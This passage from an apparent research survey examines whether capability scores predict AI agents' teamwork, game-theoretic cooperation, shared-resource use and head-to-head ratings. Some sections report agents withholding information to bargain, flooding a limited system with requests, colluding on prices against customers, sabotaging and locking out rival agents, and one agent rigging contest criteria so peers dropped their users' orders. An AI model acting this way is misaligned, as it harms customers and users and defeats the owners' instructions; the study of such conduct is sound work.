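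| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6 | 76.6 | 230 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.8 | 74.5 | 236 |

Among these six models, the correlation is about −0.5, with an interval from −0.94 to 0.51. Six models are far too few to show that capability makes leading models worse teammates. Still, a buyer who relied on the index would have picked Opus 5.5, which came fourth in teamwork. Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 are less than one point apart on the index but 11 points apart in teamwork. The teamwork difference is larger than the uncertainty in the two scores, although Wu and colleagues picked this pair because the difference is so large.

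Artificial Analysis also reports each model's index score at its highest reasoning setting, while Wu and colleagues measured teamwork at the lightest. For the ten models with an index score at the matching setting, the correlation between the two scores is 0.85. More reasoning doesn't remove the mismatch at the top of the rankings either. At high effort, Opus 5.5 scored 76.8, still behind Argon, Astra and Sol.

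#### What it means to score only solved tasks

Wu and colleagues count a task only if the model solved it alone. This is sensible, because a model that can't do a calculation will also fail to do it in a team, and that failure isn't evidence about its teamwork. But the rule also means the comparison can't show whether working in a team helps a model with tasks it fails alone.

The teamwork score covers only tasks that a model solved alone, so it understates the difference a buyer would see between models. GPT-6 Astra's score is four times that of gpt-oss-120b, but Astra also solved more of the 240 tasks alone (238, compared with 129). If a model that fails a task alone also fails it in a team, Astra would pass about 76% of all 240 tasks with a difficult teammate and gpt-oss-120b about 10%, which is a ratio of more than seven. Solo ability therefore matters more to someone who needs the job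 done than the teamwork scores imply.

Each model is also tested on a different set of tasks. Tasks that more models fail alone tend to be harder as team tests too, so under this rule weaker models skip some of the hardest tests. Wu and colleagues estimated how each model would have done on the tests it didn't take. Including these estimates hardly changed the ranking. The scores of the ten best entries, which include runs at high effort, fell by 0.1 points on average, while those of the other 14 fell by 1.9 points on average and 3.9 at most.

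Luck could have the opposite effect and strengthen the correlation between capability and teamwork. Each model had only one attempt at each task alone, and the task counted if that attempt succeeded. A model that can solve a task half the time might succeed on that attempt, but it would still fail about half of its later runs even if its teamwork were perfect. Weak models presumably have more such tasks, so they would look like worse teammates than they are. Gpt-oss-120b failed 35% of its tasks with the well-behaved teammate, although it had solved all of them alone. Some of those failures probably came from the difficulty of working in a team, and some could be due to luck on the first attempt.

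A more basic limit is that the benchmark measures how one model behaves among teammates that are mostly the same for every model tested, not how well a group does with different models in it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to test whether their score predicts how much a model adds to other team tasks, beyond what its capability already predicts.

#### Good listeners who give in

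Handling conflict is the only dimension on which more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation with the index was −0.34, but with 17 models the confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.2, so there may be no real trend.

In a typical conflict task, two groups divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each item is worth a different number of points to each side, and the model has to find the split with the highest combined points. The flagship models found it every time when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs. With a calm negotiating partner, they found it in 84% of runs. When the partner pressured them, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave, the models found it in 14%. They asked about the partner's needs in 99% of those runs, and then accepted the partner's offer in 81%.

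People also seem to have trouble finding these deals. Only one of the 13 human pairs whose recorded negotiations supplied tasks reached the best total, but each person was bargaining for their own points, not the total.

The 14% figure makes the failure look worse than it is. The benchmark gives a score of 1 for the best deal, 0.5 for holding firm without reaching it, and 0 for giving in, even if the deal is nearly as good. In one negotiation, Opus 5.5 proposed a split worth 39 points and then gave in to one worth 37. On average, the flagship models' deals under pressure reached 95% of the best possible total.

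Scoring by total points instead would favour different models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest conflict score, 53, but 17% of its negotiations ended without a deal. If those negotiations count as zero, it secured about 75% of the available points. Gemini 4 Argon, with a conflict score of 30, secured about 94%. So whether capability predicts success in these tasks depends on whether success means resisting pressure or getting a high point total.

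### Ten copies that gain nothing by withholding

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the study in which o3-mini did better than the stronger o3, tested groups of ten copies of the same model. The agents work at an invented company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with some of the 100 pieces of information and always has two open tasks, each of which needs four pieces. A public directory shows who holds each piece. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps a copy.

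Every agent is instructed to maximise the company's total revenue. But the agent that submits a task gets the credit for it, so helping a colleague doesn't change the helper's own revenue. The best policy is to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as possible. A program that follows this policy completes about 204 tasks, which serves as the optimum.

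Across eight models from 2025, the correlation between group output and ratings on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) was 0.16. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The true correlation could therefore be strongly positive or negative, and the claim that capability "does not predict cooperation" is too strong. The interval even includes the correlation of 0.76 that Wu and colleagues found between Arena ratings and teamwork.

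The more informative part of the study concerns the causes. In one variation, the system automatically requested every missing piece, and the agents only had to send information and submit tasks. In another, the system automatically fulfilled every request, and the agents only had to ask and submit. A further variation spelled out the best policy in the instructions. All figures are percentages of the optimum:

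| Model | Ordinary runs | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Policy spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 |

The study concludes that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the work but held back information. The evidence for this is good for o3. Its output rose from 17% to 95% of the optimum when the system sent information automatically. It explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining in 39% of its private notes, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, almost tripled its output. A model's written reasoning may not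 reveal why it acts as it does, but here the effects of automatic sending and the bonus support the same conclusion as the notes.

The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. In ordinary runs it answered 95% of requests, and almost none of its private notes mentioned withholding. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the automatic system made the requests. It also became worse at submitting tasks that were ready, which doesn't involve helping others. The system asks every agent that holds a missing piece, so o3-mini may have had too many messages to handle.

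The paper's figures for o3-mini also conflict. The main results give 103 completed tasks per run, while the analysis of private notes gives 27, or 13% of the optimum. If the lower figure were right, o3-mini would have done slightly worse than o3, and the study's best-known reversal would disappear.

Adding a few lines of instructions that spelled out the policy moved DeepSeek-R1 from fourth place to first and doubled GPT-5-mini's output. The models and their benchmark scores were the same, so a forecast of a group's output would have to account for the instructions as well as the model.

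### Facts that only one member knows

Unlike the company game, hidden-profile tasks don't let agents look up who has the information they need. Psychologists designed these tasks to test whether groups pool what their members know separately. The tasks divide the facts among the members so that the group will choose badly unless it pools them.

Suppose four people have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four strengths, but each person knows a different one. Everyone therefore starts with three reasons for A and one for B, although the group has four reasons for B. Groups of people often discuss what everyone already knows and never mention the rest.

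Anthropic used tasks of this kind in an experiment where groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time and groups running other models were right at most 36% of the time. The agents voted after a discussion. There were 400 trials per model, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Tossing a coin would have given the right answer half the time. Most of the models did worse than that because the facts known to every agent pointed to the wrong option, and the discussion did too little to correct this.

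Anthropic's conclusion that performance rises with a model's intelligence is plausible, but most of the rise comes from a single model, Mythos 5. Someone using a broad capability index might have picked Mythos 5 as the best choice but would have had a hard time predicting such a large jump.

Hidden-profile tasks require agents to take seriously information that only one teammate reports. Anthropic also tested the opposite skill, recognising when a single teammate is lying. One agent had to choose routes based on reports from four scripted scouts and was not told that one was unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Training a model to trust its teammates more might improve its results on hidden-profile tasks but also make it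 easier to deceive. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so the two skills are at least compatible.

### Teams and their best member

People who form a team from different models need to know whether it will do better than its best member alone. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four agents that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

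Pappu and colleagues took some of their tasks from psychology. In one, astronauts have crashed on the moon and must rank 15 items by their importance for survival. The researchers gave one agent NASA's reasons for its ranking, and measured the error in each answer by adding up how many places each item was from its position in NASA's ranking. The informed agent had an error of 15 when it worked alone. A team with one informed agent and three uninformed ones had an error of 25, and it did no better when all the agents knew which one was informed.

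Four informed agents together had an error of only 16, so discussion itself did little harm. The problem was that uninformed agents proposed compromises between their own rankings and the expert's, and teams that did this more had larger errors. The expert had even less influence in larger teams. But compromising also meant that an agent trying to sabotage the ranking had little effect. These tasks used fairly weak models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and stronger ones might defer to the expert more readily.

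Another experiment gave mixed teams 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Four of the teams included stronger models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, but the mathematics team consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and two even weaker models. Pappu and colleagues report that the teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%, but this isn't a comparison with the best member. It is a comparison with the share of questions that at least one member got right:

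| Benchmark | Best member alone | Team | Team that knows who is best on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
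| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The 41.1% gap is the relative difference between 28% and 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. The team scored only one point lower than its best member. On four of the five benchmarks, the two differed by at most two points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 questions. The team was clearly behind only in mathematics, by 10.5 points.

The share of questions that at least one member gets right is also an unrealistic target, especially for multiple-choice tests. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time, but the group can't work out which one by collaborating.

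The best member's solo score therefore predicted the team's score well on four of the five benchmarks. This is mildly encouraging for single-agent evaluations but less so for teams, since the other three members made the team more expensive to run without measurably improving its accuracy. Teams beat their best member on four benchmarks when they knew which member was most reliable on each question. But Pappu and colleagues identified that member using the correct answers, which nobody could do for a question whose answer isn't yet known.

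The team scored lower on every benchmark when it voted without discussion. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 14% by voting and twice that with discussion, nearly as high as the 29% that its best member, GPT-5, scored alone. The other members scored 12.5% to 15% alone, so a simple vote probably often overruled the one agent that was right.

Pairs of coding agents did much worse than a single agent in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 652 tasks. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program. Each agent worked on a separate copy and could send messages to the other. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

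Communication made the agents' changes collide less often but didn't significantly improve their success rate, although they used up to a fifth of their actions on it. They agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% of them to an agent that had been told its partner's plan and then worked as if the partner weren't going to carry it out.

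On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four.

A buyer could have identified the weakest of the five models from its solo score, since it did badly both alone and in pairs. For the strongest models, a buyer relying on solo scores would have overestimated the pair's success by a factor of about two. That factor probably depends on the design of the test. Khatua and colleagues deliberately chose features that affect the same code, and neither agent could run the merged program before the final tests. An agent working alone could see all its changes together and fix any that didn't work together.

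## Experiments where agents' interests partly conflict

The pairs of coding agents failed even though both agents had the same goal, a working program. Mixed-motive tasks add another difficulty, because an agent can sometimes gain at the others' expense. Economists have long studied such situations by having people play small games with fixed payoffs, and researchers now have AI models play the same games.

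### How sound reasoning can lower everyone's payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect (let the other down) without knowing the other's choice. These are the payoffs that Affonso (2026) used in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
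| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns you 5 points instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns you 1 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore better either way, so two players who both work this out get 1 point each, while two who miss the argument and cooperate get 3 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. "Defect" would be the right answer in a game theory exam, so a model that does better in the exam could earn less against a copy of itself.

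Players have a reason to cooperate when they play several rounds, because each can punish the other's defection later. But if both know that the tenth round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both should defect. Cooperating in the ninth round then can't lead to cooperation in the tenth, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who follow it earn 10 points over ten rounds, instead of the 30 they would earn by always cooperating.

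Shared resources create a similar problem. Suppose two diners agree to split the bill. A cheap meal costs 5 and is worth 5 to the person who eats it, while an expensive one costs 15 and is worth 12. Ordering the expensive meal gives a diner 7 more in value but adds only 5 to their half of the bill. If both order it, each pays 15 for a meal worth 12.

Better reasoning can also help, so even in theory the effect of capability depends on the game. In another of Affonso's games, players can each take up to 50 units from a stock, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. If two players both take 50, they get nothing. A player who correctly expects the other to take 50 does best to take only 20, which prevents the collapse.

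Instructions also affect how agents play. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents running Gemini Pro were told to maximise their own payoff in the current round and ignore later rounds. They eventually settled at the Nash equilibrium, as theory predicts for selfish players.

### Cooperation in 25 models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players contribute to a common pot. Most lasted ten rounds. Affonso gave the models the full history of play and told them which round was the last. The models chose between neutral letters such as J and F, so the words "cooperate" and "defect" couldn't influence their choices.

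Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played against each other, copies of themselves, and simple programs with fixed strategies. Nine stronger models played only against the programs, once per combination. One program, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

The models behaved similarly in games of competition and coordination. For example, all 25 models had coordination rates between 62% and 85% in games where players gain by making matching choices. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once.

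| Line of models | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% |
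| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso reports that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The OpenAI figure compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation fell to 6.3%, still an eightfold drop. Affonso also writes that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times more often than GPT-4o Mini, but the defection rate rose only from about 50% to 94%. The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperates about as often as GPT-4o Mini did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperates less than its predecessor.

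#### What capability predicted

Newer models in a line are generally more capable, but OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with each generation, while Google's became more cooperative. A buyer could not have predicted from higher benchmark scores alone whether an upgrade would cooperate more or less.

Size was a better predictor of cooperation within a generation. The Nano, Mini and full versions of GPT-4.1 cooperated 15%, 39% and 54% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated much less than the larger Claude models released alongside it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro were an exception, cooperating at almost the same rate. Affonso claims that these tendencies can't be inferred from capability benchmarks, but he doesn't report a correlation with any benchmark, so he hasn't tested the claim.

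He calls the developer the dominant predictor, but going by his table of rates, the developer accounts for a little over a third of the variation among the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The rest is variation between models from the same company.

Some of the differences in cooperation also come from the models' opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only the fixed programs, and its opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which also played other models. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after one defected, while Haiku did so 68.5% and 5.1% of the time. These rates imply that if both had faced opponents who cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%, a much smaller gap than between their actual rates of 71.5% and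 39.8%. This adjustment probably overcorrects, because programs like tit-for-tat cooperated with Opus partly in response to its own cooperation. Differences in opponents also don't explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

#### When a model stops cooperating

A model's average cooperation rate may not show that it defects at the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth and last, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 47% to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people.

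Gemini's late defection is closer to the game-theoretic solution. It isn't clear why the Claude models don't do the same. Affonso suggests they may value cooperation for its own sake, but he can't rule out that they don't apply the backward argument to these games.

Players can also get a higher payoff with a lower cooperation rate. In one of Affonso's versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points. Two players who took turns defecting would have a cooperation rate of only 50% but would average 3.5 points each per round, while two who always cooperated would get 3.

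### The same model in a different test

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games, but in 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds in *The Memory Curse* (2026). Both figures could be correct, because the experiments used different games, opponents and prompts, but a buyer who treated either one as a fixed property of the model would be misled.

*The Memory Curse* varied how much of the game's history the models saw. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1% of the time with a history length of 1 and 25.3% with a history length of 80. Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 12B stayed at 100% throughout. The models chose without reasoning first in these runs, which may have affected the results. The results are still a reason for caution, because an agent that works with the same partners for weeks will have a much longer history than most tests provide.

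*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of one model play each other in seven types of game, scored so that 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types. It scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public-goods games and battle of the sexes, in which both players want to meet but prefer different places. Scores varied widely among the smaller, open-weight models, and the larger of these weren't consistently better. The type of game mattered more than model size. Since the two strong models generally did well, capability may still help over a wide range, as it did with teamwork scores.

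#### Twenty-five agents built on one model

The software around the model also makes a difference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents that all ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote only the surrounding software, such as the agent's memory and the steps it takes before deciding.

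The agents played out five kinds of social situation in text. Merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, villages tried to form an alliance against raiders, friends chose a pub, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on new ones with unfamiliar partners. In some scenarios, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, while in others the agent joined a group that already had its own way of behaving.

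The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 for the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario to 1 for the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' simple baseline agent. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where an agent needed to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

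All 25 agents used Gemma 2 9B, so a single-agent score for that model would have given the same forecast for each of them and could not have picked the winner. The contest also can't show whether agents built on a stronger model would have done better. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during practice than in the final evaluation. Testing an agent in a group is evidently not enough for a good forecast if the situations and partners change.

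### Telling agents how similar they are

The argument for defecting assumes that the two players choose independently, which is reasonable for two strangers but doubtful for two copies of the same model. If your opponent will almost certainly make the same choice as you, the realistic outcomes are 3 points each for cooperating or 1 point each for defecting, so cooperating looks better.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it because your own cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate, but causal decision theorists reject it because your choice doesn't cause the other player's.

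In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, telling each model how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. This included Gemini 3 Flash, although it cooperated 56.8% of the time in Affonso's mostly ten-round games.

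| Model | Response as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From always defecting at 0% to always cooperating, which starts somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity and never at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Chooses more or less at random, with a slow rise in cooperation |

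Each model made only ten decisions at each level, so the exact percentages are rough, but the differences between always and never are clear. Without the similarity score, the modern models would have behaved identically in the test. Their choices depend on what they are told about their partner, and they differ in how they use that information.

Kundu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of this behaviour. Suppose a player who considers switching to another strategy believes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b. A strategy that everyone follows is stable if no player expects to gain by switching. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0. When b is 1, each player expects all the others to switch too, so the stable strategy is the one that is best for everyone if they all follow it.

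In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, a player who leaves mutual cooperation expects:

1 × b + 5 × (1 − b) = 5 − 4b

A player who stays in mutual cooperation earns 3 points, so cooperation is stable when b is at least one half. A player who leaves mutual defection expects 3b points, which is more than the 1 point from staying when b is above one third. The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them make a similar calculation. That reasoning was mostly about maximising their own payoff and seldom about the good of the group. Changing the payoffs shifted their choices roughly as the theory predicts.

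Similarity helps less in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that, with n players, a player's payoff at a stable strategy falls short of its payoff under the best common strategy by at most (1 − b^(n−1)) times the difference between that player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With b = 0.9, this bound is 10% of the payoff range for two players and 61% for ten. These are worst cases, but the models did have much more trouble cooperating when they had more than one partner.

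It is also unclear whether anyone should rely on such scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a score but gave no value. A dishonest partner could presumably exploit this by claiming to be similar.

Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more. If models act on those attitudes, stronger ones might cooperate more readily with their own copies, but not necessarily with others.

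### Too many agents for the resource

In many practical cases, agents compete for something with limited capacity, such as charging points or space on a server. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. If too many tried, the system was overloaded. He varied four things:

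- whether the agents ran the same model or different ones
- whether each agent adjusted its behaviour in response to success and failure
- whether agents could form groups with others that behaved similarly
- how scarce the resource was

When the ratio of capacity to the number of agents was below about 0.5, the simplest population had the fewest overloads. Above about 0.6, the populations with different models and learning had almost none. Letting agents form groups reduced overload when the resource was scarce and slightly increased it when the resource was plentiful. The agents typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. A group of three that acts together will overload a resource with room for two, but not one with room for five.

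The simplest population is an odd baseline, however, because its agents don't use a language model's forecast. Each one tries to use the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. When there is room for one of the seven agents, each tries one time in seven, and the standard formula for independent attempts gives an overload in 26% of rounds. The agents that learned and formed groups overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds. When there is room for five, the simple agents overload it 36% of the time and the agents that learn and form groups almost never do. Johnson recommends cheap, identical software when seven electric cars share two charging points, but the simple rule works only if the software is told how many cars and charging points there are.

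"Intelligence" in Johnson's title refers to a more varied and adaptive population of agents, so the result is little evidence about models with better benchmark scores. The models have 124 to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, and they only predict the next number in a list of past demand. Each agent follows its model's forecast or does the opposite, depending on a setting assigned at the start. The "learning" changes this setting, not the model. Johnson reports that he and a colleague, Mori, ran the same kind of game with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that larger models did worse. That is more relevant to capability, but three models from three companies differ in much more than size.

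Agents can also overload a resource by requesting it too often. Suppose two agents share a server that divides its capacity in proportion to the requests each one sends. If both send one request a second, each gets half. If one doubles its rate, it gets two thirds. If both double their rates, each gets half again, but the server has twice as many requests to handle. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern with five agents that offered services such as image and video processing. Each requested a reasonable amount of computation for its own users, but together they requested more than the server had.

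Anthropic saw an extreme case when several agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent had found a competent way to push its own jobs, and the result was worse because copies tend to think alike. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

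### When cooperation harms someone else

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the agents cooperated with each other at their customers' expense. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which they bought wholesale for 10, and each had to maximise its own profit. In this type of game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price nears cost. Undercutting the other sellers is equivalent to defecting.

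When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public list of offers.

Matching prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs should also end up at the same price when they compete fully. Collusion would keep that price further above cost. If Anthropic is right to call the result collusion, it shows that a single measure of cooperation can mislead, since these agents would look highly cooperative to each other but selfish to a customer.

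### Three agents with incompatible orders

The conflict in which agents repeatedly stopped each other's programs came from another Anthropic experiment. Three copies of a Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same program on the same machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Only one version could end up in use, so the agents couldn't all carry out their orders.

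With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them into four outcomes: one agent won by force, by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or nothing was settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement.

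Anthropic's results don't fit very well with its conclusion that prosocial behaviour and other capabilities are independent ("orthogonal"). If they were, a model's capability wouldn't predict how its conflicts ended. But the two older models did worst, while Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled most conflicts within two hours. Mythos 5, which almost always reached a truce, was also the best at pooling scattered facts and at coping with a lying informant.

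Some evidence supports Anthropic's view. Opus 4.6 is a larger model than Sonnet 4.6, yet its conflicts also mostly ended badly. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so they were better at ending conflicts but not reliably gentler during them. More capable agents can take control faster and work out sooner that the others are following orders. A score based on the final outcome would rise with capability, but a score based on whether an agent ever used force might not. "Not perfectly related" would be a fairer summary than "independent".

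Even the relation with final outcomes may not be due to capability, because newer Claude models have had different training as well as more of it. The trend also may not hold for other companies' models. All the models in this experiment came from one company, and in Affonso's games OpenAI's small models became less cooperative as they improved.

A truce may also not be what the agents' owners wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the group avoided a damaging fight, but the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

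## Contests between models

As the Rust agent's win suggests, the result of a contest depends on the rules and the opponent. A model's score on fixed tasks contains no information about the opponent. Forecasting the winner requires a skill rating for each side and a formula that converts the two ratings into a probability of winning.

### Turning wins into a rating

In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that A beats B:

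P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calculated chess ratings for language models, including 1325 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 933 for GPT-5.2. The 392-point difference gives Gemini an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−392/400)) against GPT-5.2, or about 90%, counting a draw as half a win.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve, with the benchmark's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. But opponents change, unlike a benchmark's difficulty.

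The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength γ instead:

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ, so the two formulas are the same model in different units. If A wins 30 of 40 games against B, the best estimate is that A is three times as strong as B, a gap of 191 Elo points. With many players, a computer searches for the strengths that make the full set of results most probable.

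For contests with several players and one winner, the Plackett-Luce model divides a player's skill λ by the total skill in the game:

P(i wins) = λ_i / (sum of λ over all players)

GPT-5.5 has a skill of 5.64 in the elimination game Agent Island. Against six players with a skill of 1 each, its chance of winning is 5.64/11.64, or 48%. Against six of its strongest rivals, whose combined skill is 14.25, its chance falls to 5.64/19.89, or 28%, though its own skill is unchanged. These estimates assume that the odds between two players stay the same whoever else takes part.

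### Why one number can fail

Suppose three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. To predict the winners, Elo would have to rate paper above rock, scissors above paper, and rock above scissors, which is impossible. If everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo rates all three the same and gives each player a 50% chance in every game, although each pairing always has the same winner. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) says Elo has "no predictive power" in such games.

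Real players rarely make the same choice every time. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) includes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player makes their favourite choice 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The player who favours paper beats the one who favours rock in 81.5% of games, loses 9.25% and draws the rest, but Elo still predicts an even match.

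Copies of a player can make Elo predict the wrong winner. If nine more rock players join the original three players, paper wins ten of its eleven games and scissors loses ten of its eleven. Elo then rates paper far above scissors, even though scissors beats paper every time. This could happen in practice, because anyone can enter many copies of an AI model. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a rating that doesn't change when someone adds copies of a player. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes a method with the same aim, and a version of Elo that can represent cycles because it gives each player several numbers.

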